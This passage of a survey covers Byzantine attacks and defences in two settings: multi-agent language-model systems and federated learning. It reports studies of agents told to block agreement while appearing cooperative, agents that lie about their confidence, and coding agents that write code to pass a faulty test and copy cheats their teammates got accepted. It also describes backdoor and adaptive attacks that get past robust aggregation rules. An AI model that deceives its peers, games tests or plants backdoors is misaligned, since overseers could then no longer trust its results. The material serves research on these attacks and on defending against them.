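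In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on a network of mobile radios that look for a free frequency. Each radio sends a one-bit report to a fusion centre through relays over an imperfect link, and a panel that reflects radio waves in adjustable directions improves reception. The radios' detection and false-alarm probabilities change as their users move. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers don't need to know these probabilities to attack optimally, so a designer cannot count on changing conditions to protect the network. The damage depends mainly on the fraction of radios that are Byzantine, and their simulations supported this analysis.

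### AI agents that have to choose a number

The detectors above follow fixed formulas. AI agents instead use language models to interpret each other's messages and choose a response, so even an honest agent may fail to follow a sensible procedure.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether such agents can agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number and doesn't care which number wins. The game proceeds in rounds:

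1. Every agent proposes a number and gives a short reason, which all the others receive.
2. Every agent votes to stop or continue.
3. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision.

A game ends in valid consensus if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. Of 600 games without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse, with the success rate falling from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for 16.

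These games were easy in principle, because all messages arrived on time and every agent received the same proposals. If all agents had adopted the lowest number proposed in the first round, every game without Byzantine agents would have succeeded after one exchange. The instructions did not include this rule. The agents were told to see what most others were proposing and to help the group converge, but not what to do when all the proposals differed.

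Qwen3-14B agents also reached valid consensus less often when the instructions said that some agents might be Byzantine, even though all were honest. They succeeded in 59.1% of games with this warning and 75.4% without it, and needed half as many rounds without it.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. They instructed the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one Byzantine agent greatly reduced the success rate. Most failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents seldom agreed on an invalid result.

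The stopping rule partly explains this pattern. With one Byzantine agent that always votes to continue, six of the eight honest agents must vote to stop. With two, seven must, and with three or four, all eight must. Byzantine agents can thus block a decision without persuading any honest agent. Requiring fewer votes to end the game would reduce timeouts, but it could also end more games before the honest agents agreed.

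The attackers were weaker than those in the classical theorems because they could not equivocate: they had to send the same message to everybody. But the honest agents were small models from a single family, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies use for demanding work in 2026. There were also only 25 games for each number of Byzantine agents, so a success rate near one half is uncertain by about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

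### Why other agents seemed to tolerate six faults in seven

An earlier study by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, seems to contradict these results. They reported that groups of seven agents could solve mathematics problems with six malicious members, and noted that this far exceeds the classical limit, under which fewer than one-third of members can be malicious.

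The method is a form of confidence-weighted voting. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour has a higher score, and the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average score. In one version, the agents state their own confidence, and in the other, a small classifier called a probe estimates it from the model's internal activity while it answers.

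With the probe, all seven agents reached the right answer to every mathematics problem when each could communicate with all the others, although only one had started with it. When the agents stated their confidence themselves, the group was right on 90% of the mathematics problems but only 30% of a set of safety questions.

One reason for the contrast with Berdoz and colleagues is the task. Each agent can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so a single agent with a correct solution can convince the others. In the number game, no proposal is better than any other, so the agents have nothing to check and need a shared rule for choosing.

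The "malicious" agents in the two studies also differ. Zheng and colleagues used weaker language models that tried to answer correctly. In a preliminary test with six weaker agents and one stronger one, 63% of the first answers to mathematics problems were right. Even if the stronger agent was always right, the weaker ones were right about 57% of the time. They followed the protocol, so they would usually be called honest nodes that were often mistaken. The one-third limit applies to nodes that may do anything, so a result for nodes that try to help does not show that the limit can be exceeded.

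Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, and picked them so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly. Even with randomly chosen questions, a score of ten out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of around 70%.

### Agents that lie about their confidence

A Byzantine agent can report any level of confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) tests the effect of an agent that always claims to be completely certain. Most of the groups contained four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one Byzantine agent, which gave a weak model's answers with a confidence of 1.

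They compared the method of Zheng and colleagues with one in which agents ignore the confidence that others report. Each agent repeats the following steps, six times in the experiments:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own language model to score each answer it receives, as well as its own.
3. It discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the method is designed for.
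4. It answers the question again, taking the remaining answers and their scores into account.

The table gives the strong agents' accuracy before and after communication, when all agents could communicate with one another:

| Questions | Strong agents | Byzantine agents among seven | Voting by reported confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
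| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| 500 competition mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Confidence-weighted voting failed because no honest agent can report a confidence above 1, so the liar's answer wins or ties for first no matter how many honest agents disagree. A more capable model does not solve this problem. Four agents running GPT-5.6-sol answered every contest question correctly on their own, but the voting rule then replaced most of their answers with false ones.

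When the receiver does the scoring, the liar no longer has this power, and the method withstood three Byzantine agents among seven. But the strong agents gained little from the group, and those running GPT-5.6-sol would have done better without communicating. The weaker agents sometimes gained more. On the set of 500 problems, their accuracy rose from 42% to 55%. This took 91 calls to a language model per question, compared with one for an agent working alone.

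Lee and colleagues also proved a guarantee for networks in which each agent hears from only some of the others. If the network is connected densely enough and no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This resembles the validity condition for ordinary agreement. However, the guarantee is based on the agent's own scores, which can be wrong, so an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

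The Byzantine agents were also fairly crude, since they did not adapt their answers to the agents that would judge them. A dishonest agent could write a plausible solution with a well-hidden error. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often this would succeed, because they tested only one kind of attack.

### When an honest quorum is wrong

Receivers can filter out a wrong answer only if they recognise that it is wrong. If all the honest agents have the same blind spot, they give the wrong answer a high score and the right one a low score. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, July 2026) treats this problem formally.

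In one example, several AI validators review a request to let a program change a company's live systems instead of only reading them. Each validator identifies itself correctly, examines the same evidence, signs one vote and sends it on time. A quorum approves the request, although the request breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system separate. No validator has lied or broken the protocol, so the approval is formally valid even though the decision is wrong.

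A small change to the opening example shows how much this matters. Seven detectors that are each right 90% of the time produce a wrong majority in only 0.27% of cases if their errors are independent. Now suppose that in 5% of cases all seven make the same mistake. To keep each detector's total error rate at 10%, it must err independently in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The probability of a wrong majority is then

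$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.00024 \approx 0.0502.$$

The group errs about 5% of the time, nearly 19 times as often as it would if the detectors' errors were independent. Almost all of these errors come from the shared mistake, so adding more detectors of the same kind would barely help. More generally, He and Yu proved that if enough members to form a quorum share a mistake with probability p, the group decides wrongly with probability at least p.

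Each detector's accuracy is 90% with or without the shared mistake, so the detectors must be tested on the same cases, not one at a time, to reveal it. Any given pair of detectors would err together in 5.3% of cases instead of the 1% expected from independent errors, and all seven would fail together in about 50 of 1,000 cases.

He and Yu also adapted the quorum rules of classical protocols. Let q be the number of approvals a proposal needs. Let e be the largest number of honest validators that will approve the same wrong proposal, and u the largest number that will fail to approve a correct one. Both limits may fail with a small stated probability. The conditions are

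$$q > f+e, \qquad 2q-n>f, \qquad q\le n-f-u.$$

The first prevents a wrong proposal from passing, even if all f Byzantine validators support it. The second prevents two conflicting proposals from both passing. The third lets a correct proposal pass even if the Byzantine validators stay silent.

The second condition, which ensures agreement, does not contain e, because an honest validator that is mistaken still signs only one of two conflicting proposals and so cannot split the group. A system can therefore satisfy the agreement condition by a wide margin and still regularly approve wrong proposals. He and Yu also proved that a rule based only on identities, signatures and votes cannot guarantee correct decisions, because a correct proposal and a wrong one could receive the same votes. The system needs other information, such as a trusted check of the proposal or a measured limit on how often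 validators err together.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The values of f and e can change while agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments in November with about 20,000 AI agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so every correct program failed that test. Their instructions were not to write code specially for the tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

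Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier programs and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Team members also cheated without an example to follow, and 33% did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

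Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied the approach. Vaid suggests that an accepted label acts as permission, while the program demonstrates a method that works. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

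Vaid built networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, and no program carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents were honest. Where the honest planted agents posted no warnings, the share of the other 191 agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated without a cheat to copy, after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

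An agent that breaks the rules counts towards f, whether an intruder controls it or it has copied a teammate. An estimate of ten Byzantine agents in such a network would have been right at the start but too low a few rounds later. The number rose in every round, though it ended below 85, the most that agreement among 256 nodes can tolerate. In a small team whose record includes a cheat that was accepted, most members may cheat after a single round.

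Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. In the large networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. In the smaller teams, a chat warning worked better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, so that a warning can reach the team first.

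Replacing agents may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing agents resembles the regular recovery of replicas that Castro and Liskov recommended, but a fresh agent that reads the old record would see the cheat again.

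All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In the large networks, no agents cheated on a second problem, so the behaviour does not always persist. It is also unclear how strongly misconduct spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to influence.

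### Mixing different models

If copies of one model share its mistakes and its response to bad examples, a group of different models should be safer. Suppose the seven detectors come from three families, with three detectors in one and two in each of the others. Each family has its own shared mistake, which occurs in 5% of cases, and the families' errors are independent. Every detector is still right 90% of the time. No family can now form a majority alone, and the group's error rate falls from 5.0% to 1.8%.

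That is still almost seven times the rate for fully independent detectors. Most of the remaining errors occur when the family of three fails and at least one other detector also errs. The benefit also disappears quickly if the families share a blind spot. If all three families make the same mistake in 2% of cases, the group errs at least 2% of the time.

Diversity can also determine whether a safe voting threshold exists. In a hypothetical calculation, He and Yu compare two groups of seven validators with f = 1. For seven copies of one model, they assume that up to five honest validators approve the same wrong proposal and up to two fail to approve a correct one. Safety then requires seven approvals, but only four are guaranteed for a correct proposal. For a mixed group, they assume limits of two and one, respectively, and a threshold of five approvals satisfies all the conditions.

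Vaid's results for other models support mixing models, because they responded very differently to the same bad example. A single accepted cheat raised the share of cheating agents from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a mixed team, such agents would not pass the cheat on. But which models copy cheats most may depend on the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

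Validators that run different models can still make the same mistakes. Models from competing companies may have learned from the same texts, and validators may consult the same documents or use the same tools. If an intruder falsifies a document that all the validators read, using different models may not help. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written separately for the same task failed together, and conclude that designers should measure how often validators approve the same wrong proposal and give no credit for diversity alone.

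The most dangerous shared mistakes may be rare, which makes them hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a group fails together less than once in a million cases, testers would need about three million cases without a joint failure. The test cases must also resemble those the group will face, but an intruder can search for unusual ones. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurements about every 30 days, and whenever a model, tool or document collection changes.

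A different model may also be less accurate. If six detectors are each right 90% of the time and a seventh only 60%, the seventh may fail on entirely different cases and still cause more wrong group decisions than another detector of the first kind would. The Chair-Varshney rule would give the seventh less weight, but the rule requires knowing that detector's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. Experiments by Lee and colleagues showed that a detector's reported confidence is no substitute for that knowledge.

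## Experiments on training under attack

The proofs about training bound the error that Byzantine workers can cause, but they do not establish how many images a model will then misclassify. They also do not show whether an attacker can exploit the cases they exclude, such as when honest gradients are too noisy for Krum's guarantee to apply. Researchers have studied both questions by attacking their own training runs.

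Most of these experiments follow the same design. The researchers simulate a server and between ten and about fifty workers, of which a fixed share are Byzantine. The workers train a small neural network on a public collection of labelled images, usually MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). The researchers then measure accuracy, the share of 10,000 unseen images that the model classifies correctly. Guessing would give about 10% on either collection. All messages arrive on time, and the server usually knows f exactly.

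Researchers make the honest workers' data differ by giving each worker a different mixture of classes. They typically draw the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution with one adjustable parameter. When this parameter is 0.1, a few classes dominate each worker's data, and when it is 10, the mixtures are nearly alike.

### Lies within the normal spread

Early tests used false updates that were easy to detect because they lay far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that this had made the defences look better than they were. False updates that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones got past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, and the attackers did not need to see the honest workers' data to create them.

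A CIFAR-10 model was 59.6% accurate without an attack. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack cut that accuracy by about half. The relative loss was 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum, leaving the model about 33% accurate with the trimmed mean and about 20% accurate with Krum. With Krum, the model lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the workers were corrupt.

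Plain averaging lost only 28%, less than any of the defences, because the many honest vectors diluted the small errors in the dishonest ones. Averaging is still unsafe because a single worker can control the result by sending a huge vector.

Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean, although it adds a second layer of protection. Its first step discards vectors far from the others, and these may be honest. In a similar test on MNIST, 12 of 51 workers were corrupt. Bulyan's first step keeps 27 of the 51 vectors, and if all 12 false vectors are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44% before the second step.

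These results do not contradict the proof for Krum. With 51 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the proof requires the noise in an honest vector to be less than about 5% of the gradient's length. Baruch and colleagues did not measure this ratio, but their CIFAR-10 model had about a million parameters, and noise adds up over parameters. Even when the condition holds, the proof does not rule out training that ends at a poor model.

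The attack did less damage on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues explain that honest workers soon send similar vectors when the task is easy, so a false vector stands out unless it is close to them. On a harder task, the honest vectors differ more, and a false one can be further from the correct value without being noticed.

### Momentum and noisy gradients

Local momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, makes honest workers' messages vary less, so false ones are harder to disguise. Ruan and colleagues' theory predicts that local momentum removes the error caused by noise but not the error caused by differences in the workers' data. To test this, they trained models on MNIST with 17 workers, using MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median.

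The first experiments had no attackers, so that gradient noise and differences between the workers' data could be varied separately. When workers held very different digits but computed each gradient on 64 images, momentum made hardly any difference, and the robust rules stayed less accurate than plain averaging. When workers held similar data but computed each gradient on a single image, the robust rules did much worse than averaging if momentum was not used, and about as well if it was. Both results agree with the theory and show that a robust rule can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks.

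Ruan and colleagues then made four of the 17 workers Byzantine, gave the workers very different data, and computed each gradient from a single image. Momentum improved the results under all three attacks tested, but the models remained worse than one trained by averaging only the honest vectors. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

In another test, on a problem with one parameter, they used an artificial rule that in every round makes the largest error its robustness coefficient κ allows. The final error grew with κ and with the heterogeneity constant B. This checks the theory but is weak evidence about real rules, which may seldom make errors that large.

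The comparisons on images probably overstate somewhat how well all the methods perform, because Ruan and colleagues tried several step sizes for each method and reported the best result. A server under attack could not choose its step size this way without clean test data.

Researchers disagree about where to apply momentum. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the workers send ordinary gradients and the server applies momentum to the output of the robust rule. Xu and colleagues argue that workers' running averages drift apart when their data differ, which can weaken the rule. Ruan and colleagues saw no such harm in their tests. Xu and colleagues' method learned faster and more accurately than its competitors in most of their tests, which covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of short texts labelled by sentiment. But they found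 that the rule it uses limits its resilience. The server applies momentum after the rule, so momentum cannot reduce the noise in the vectors that the rule compares.

### Mixing when data differ

The tests in *Fixing by Mixing* show how much help a robust rule needs when workers hold very different data. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. All the honest workers used momentum. The table gives each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks, averaged over five runs:

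| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. Under attack, Krum with momentum did no better than guessing, so momentum did not make up for the rule's inability to handle dissimilar data. Adding nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each vector with those closest to it, raised all four rules to at least 70%. Even the trimmed mean, whose κ was already of the best possible order, gained about 52 percentage points.

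Under one of the five attacks, the geometric median did better without mixing, reaching 92% compared with 81%. But another attack reduced the geometric median without mixing to 58%. Allouah and colleagues argue that defences should be compared by their worst case, because the server has to choose its defence before the attacker chooses the attack.

Bucketing, which averages random groups of vectors, was less reliable, and its results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 21 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with only two Byzantine workers among 17 and moderately different data across workers, bucketing with either kind of median ended near 10% accuracy under the attack from 2019. The coordinate-wise median with bucketing did no better when the workers' data were nearly alike. Mixing was far more accurate in both cases.

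The MNIST figures are the highest accuracies reached during 800 training steps. A server would again need clean test data to stop training at the point of highest accuracy.

### Where training breaks down

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues also tested how well the theory of heterogeneity predicts failure. They trained a least-squares regression model with seven honest workers and three Byzantine ones. Each honest worker held one distinct data point. The server used the trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing.

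Training succeeded under all four attacks tested, but more slowly than without attackers. Theory that assumes a fixed limit on the spread of the honest gradients could not explain this success, but theory based on (G,B)-dissimilarity can, because it lets the spread grow with the size of the average gradient.

For regression they could compute the curvatures that the theory needs, so they compared the theory's upper limit on the error with the errors they measured. They used 20 honest workers and 1 to 19 Byzantine ones. The measured errors rose with the share of Byzantine workers, much as the limit did. But once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the limit was higher than the model's error before training, so it no longer guaranteed that training would reduce the error.

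Allouah and colleagues looked for the breakdown point in the experiment where each worker had images of only one digit. They used ten honest workers and one to nine Byzantine workers, which reversed the direction of their gradients. They tested Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, all with mixing. All four rules tolerated three Byzantine workers but not four, which made up more than a quarter of all workers.

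The experiment shows that the traditional limit of one half can be much too high, but it does not establish that the true limit is one quarter. Four rules failed above a quarter, though another rule might have succeeded, and a stronger attack might have defeated all four with fewer Byzantine workers. If the limit were one quarter and the formula for the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), were exact here, B² would be 2. In the regression test, training succeeded with 30% of the workers Byzantine, so a share that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

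### Fifteen attacks and 17 defences

Researchers who propose a defence choose the attacks, data and settings used to test it, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, therefore ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in a common benchmark for federated learning. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar and dissimilar data across clients, and two training methods, for 2,040 combinations. In one method each client reports after a single training step, and in the other it first trains for several rounds on its own data.

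Eight of the attacks falsify the updates to make the model less accurate. The table gives average accuracy under these eight attacks when clients report after every step. The last row gives the accuracy without an attack, averaged over the defences.

| Defence | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, dissimilar data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
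| Krum | 70% | 46% | 66% | 44% |
| MultiKrum | 70% | 46% | 67% | 46% |
| Bulyan | 70% | 45% | 65% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 63% | 56% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92% | 52% | 71% | 61% |
| Geometric median | 66% | 45% | 67% | 63% |
| Centred clipping | 73% | 47% | 62% | 54% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 52% | 26% | 41% | 24% |
| DnC | 95% | 66% | 75% | 52% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 75% | 69% |
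| No attack | 97% | 94% | 75% | 63% |

With dissimilar data, Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan were no more accurate than plain averaging on either dataset. However, the table reports mean accuracy over eight attacks, which favors averaging by obscuring that it does well under mild attacks but very badly under extreme ones.

The coordinate-wise median did better than the trimmed mean in every column of the table, although its κ is worse. This is possible because κ describes the worst possible attack, while the table averages over eight particular attacks. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean also depends on a setting for how many values to drop.

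Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed together with momentum, starts from the previous round's update. The server measures how far each new vector is from that update, shortens any difference longer than a set length, and averages the results. In the benchmark, it was hardly better than plain averaging when clients reported after every step. A simpler method that only shortens long updates reached 83% on MNIST with similar data and 62% with dissimilar data.

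Bucketing with Krum came last everywhere, possibly because it tolerates fewer attackers than Krum does alone.

DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards those furthest out along it. This worked very well when workers had similar data but much less well when honest workers also differed. Only FLTrust stayed close to the no-attack accuracy in all four columns. It gives the server a small clean dataset, which the other rules in the table do not have.

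Most defences did better when clients trained for longer before reporting. On CIFAR-10 with dissimilar data, this raised MultiKrum's accuracy from 46% to 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer local training makes large deviations easier to recognise and evens out small ones.

They also varied the share of attackers on MNIST, using 5, 10 and 24 Byzantine clients out of 50. From the lowest share to the highest, Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35%, while that of DnC and FLTrust fell by about 1%. However, DnC's processing took 735 times as long as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times for Krum, Bulyan and the medians.

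Claims about attacks held up no better than claims about defences. Random noise and reversed gradients, the oldest and simplest attacks, were among the three most damaging overall. The attack from 2019 was almost harmless on CIFAR-10, where the defences averaged 70% accuracy under it and 71% without any attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their setting for the attack's strength, which did not suit that dataset. A defence may therefore look secure in a test only because the attack was badly tuned.

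They concluded that several defences work when clients hold similar data, but almost none are robust when the data differ, as is usual in federated learning.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy intact

An attacker may prefer to plant a backdoor, so that the model works well except when its input contains a trigger, such as the white square in Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so measuring average accuracy on them cannot reveal the backdoor. Researchers can measure how often the backdoor works only because they planted it and know the trigger.

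In the benchmark, the BadNets backdoor attack lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 69.7%, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 74.2% of the pictures with the trigger. An operator who watched only accuracy would see a drop of 1.5 percentage points, which could easily have an innocent cause.

Choosing a defence by accuracy alone can therefore be a mistake. The next table gives averages on CIFAR-10 over the benchmark's other seven attacks, most of which plant backdoors:

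| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 75% | 52% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74% | 55% |
| Shortening long updates | 71% | 55% |
| Trimmed mean | 70% | 62% |
| MultiKrum | 68% | 9% |
| FLAME | 68% | 18% |
| Bulyan | 65% | 11% |
| Plain average | 64% | 58% |
| Krum | 62% | 9% |

The geometric median had the highest accuracy, but the attacks succeeded against it more than half of the time. MultiKrum was seven points less accurate but stopped most of the attacks, although it was designed for workers that try to ruin the model rather than for backdoors. Shortening long updates, which had been recommended specifically as a backdoor defence, barely helped. FLAME, a backdoor defence that groups updates by direction and adds a little noise to the result, did better.

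Krum and MultiKrum were less successful on MNIST with dissimilar data, where the same attacks succeeded between 39% and 55% of the time.

Like the accuracy tests, the proofs about training do not rule out backdoors. They limit the honest workers' average error, or its gradient, on those workers' own data. Those data contain no triggers, so a model with a backdoor can satisfy the guarantee just as well as a model without one. A smaller κ limits how far each update can stray, but an attacker may still be able to insert a backdoor through small changes over many rounds.

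### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Krum allowed few backdoors on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, but it failed badly in the earlier study by Baruch and colleagues. With 24% of the workers corrupt in that study, the backdoor worked on 95% of the pictures with the trigger when the server used Krum, 84% with Bulyan and 81% with the trimmed mean, but only 7% with plain averaging. The two studies used different networks and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable. Baruch and colleagues also designed their attack to get past rules of this kind, whereas many of the attacks in the benchmark were not aimed at Krum.

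Researchers usually test a new defence against attacks that others had already published, but a real attacker who learns which defence a server uses can design an attack for it. The accuracy measured in an experiment is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy the defence would achieve against the best possible attack, and the experiment does not show how much lower the true figure would be. This limitation affects nearly all the results above.

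Some studies tested attacks that were partly adaptive. In the test of nearest-neighbour mixing, Allouah and colleagues strengthened two of the five attacks. These two caused the lowest accuracy for all four mixed rules, between 70% and 79%, compared with 82% to 98% under the other three. Ruan and colleagues included an attack that adjusts the size of the lie to the server's rule. In the benchmark, an attack built to get past Krum was among the three most damaging overall. DnC and FLAME faced no attack built specifically for them, so their good results may be partly due to their novelty.

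### Language models

The networks in these tests are tiny by current standards. The largest in the benchmark has about 11 million parameters, while many language models have billions, so it is hard to extrapolate the results to models of that size. If the noise in each parameter stayed the same, a model a thousand times as large would have a noise vector about 32 times as long, which would make false updates harder to detect. But the gradient might grow longer too, and large models can often fit all the workers' data, which reduces heterogeneity at the end of training.

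In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (October 2026), Li, Cai and colleagues came closer to current practice by adapting the language models Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 to new tasks with some Byzantine participants. The participants left the original model unchanged and trained only small additional matrices, which they sent to the server. This common method reduces the computation needed to adapt a large model and gives the server far fewer numbers to compare. The attackers could not see the honest participants' data, and they kept their updates close to the current shared model to avoid detection.

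The defence looks for relationships among whole groups of updates, whereas Krum compares updates only in pairs. A neural network on the server learns these relationships with the help of earlier versions of the model, and the server then gives less weight to updates that do not fit them. Compared with existing defences, the method raised accuracy by 1.21% and lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 13.34%.

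The modest gain in accuracy may reflect the test as much as the defence. The models had to sort news articles and questions by topic, which is easy for a language model. Li and colleagues were worried that a malicious participant could teach the shared model to state falsehoods with confidence, which is harder to measure. A model can sort articles correctly and still repeat a planted falsehood when somebody asks about the relevant subject, just as an image classifier with a backdoor can pass an ordinary accuracy test. Both models also date from 2024, and adapting them with small matrices is a much smaller task than training all the parameters of a large model from scratch.

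## Checking work instead of outvoting it

No robust aggregation rule tolerates half or more Byzantine workers, because the server has only the information the workers send. If three of seven workers send a gradient of 1 and the other four send −1, the server can determine which is correct only if the majority is guaranteed to be honest.

A server with its own reference can check the workers' gradients without a majority vote. If it computes a gradient from a few examples it trusts and gets 0.8, the workers who sent −1 are probably wrong, however many of them there are. The server's gradient can be much too noisy for training, because the server only uses it to tell 1 from −1.

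### Computing every gradient several times

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) repeats each part of the computation only as often as necessary, rather than having every worker do all of it. Workers form groups of 2f + 1, and all members of a group compute the same sum of gradients from the same examples. At least f + 1 of them are honest and send identical answers, so the server takes the majority answer from each group and adds these answers up.

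The update is exactly the one honest workers would have produced, so there is no noise condition and no error floor. This holds even if the Byzantine workers change from step to step, which would defeat momentum's protection.

Chen and colleagues proved that any method that always recovers the exact sum needs at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient on average. With only 2f copies, f workers could report one value and f another, with no way to tell which is correct. With 45 workers and f = 5, each worker therefore does 11 times its normal work. With f = 22, each would have to process all the data, so the group would be no faster than one machine.

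They measured the cost by training a large image network on 45 machines, five of which sent a constant false vector:

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 s | 28 s | 0.1 s | 30 s |
| DRACO | 21 s | 39 s | 8 s | 68 s |
| Geometric median | 1.7 s | 40 s | 212 s | 254 s |

DRACO took nearly 13 times as long as plain averaging to compute gradients, but only 2.3 times as long to complete a whole step, because communication was so slow. On a faster network, its relative slowdown would be greater. DRACO would also compare less favorably with a robust rule that needs less computation, such as the trimmed mean, than with the geometric median.

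DRACO still relies on a majority within each group. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) removes that need by letting the server compute up to f gradients itself, which reduces the number of copies to f + 1. At least one copy is honest, so if all of them match, they are correct. If they differ, the server can compute the disputed gradient and see who lied. Each such computation exposes at least one liar, so the server needs at most f of them. For f = 5, six copies are enough instead of 11, and a group of six is safe even if five of its members are Byzantine. The method adds work for the server and some extra messages to narrow down each dispute.

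### Random audits

Copying every computation is wasteful if most workers are honest. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, recompute only a random sample and expel the cheats they find. Their protocol has no trusted server. Every peer can read all the training data, and a public random number determines which examples each must use, so any peer can repeat another's work:

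1. Each peer computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any digit of the gradient changes.
2. The peers combine the gradients with centred clipping, which limits the damage a false vector can do in one step.
3. They jointly draw random numbers that nobody can predict or control. These numbers select some peers as validators and assign each one a peer to check.
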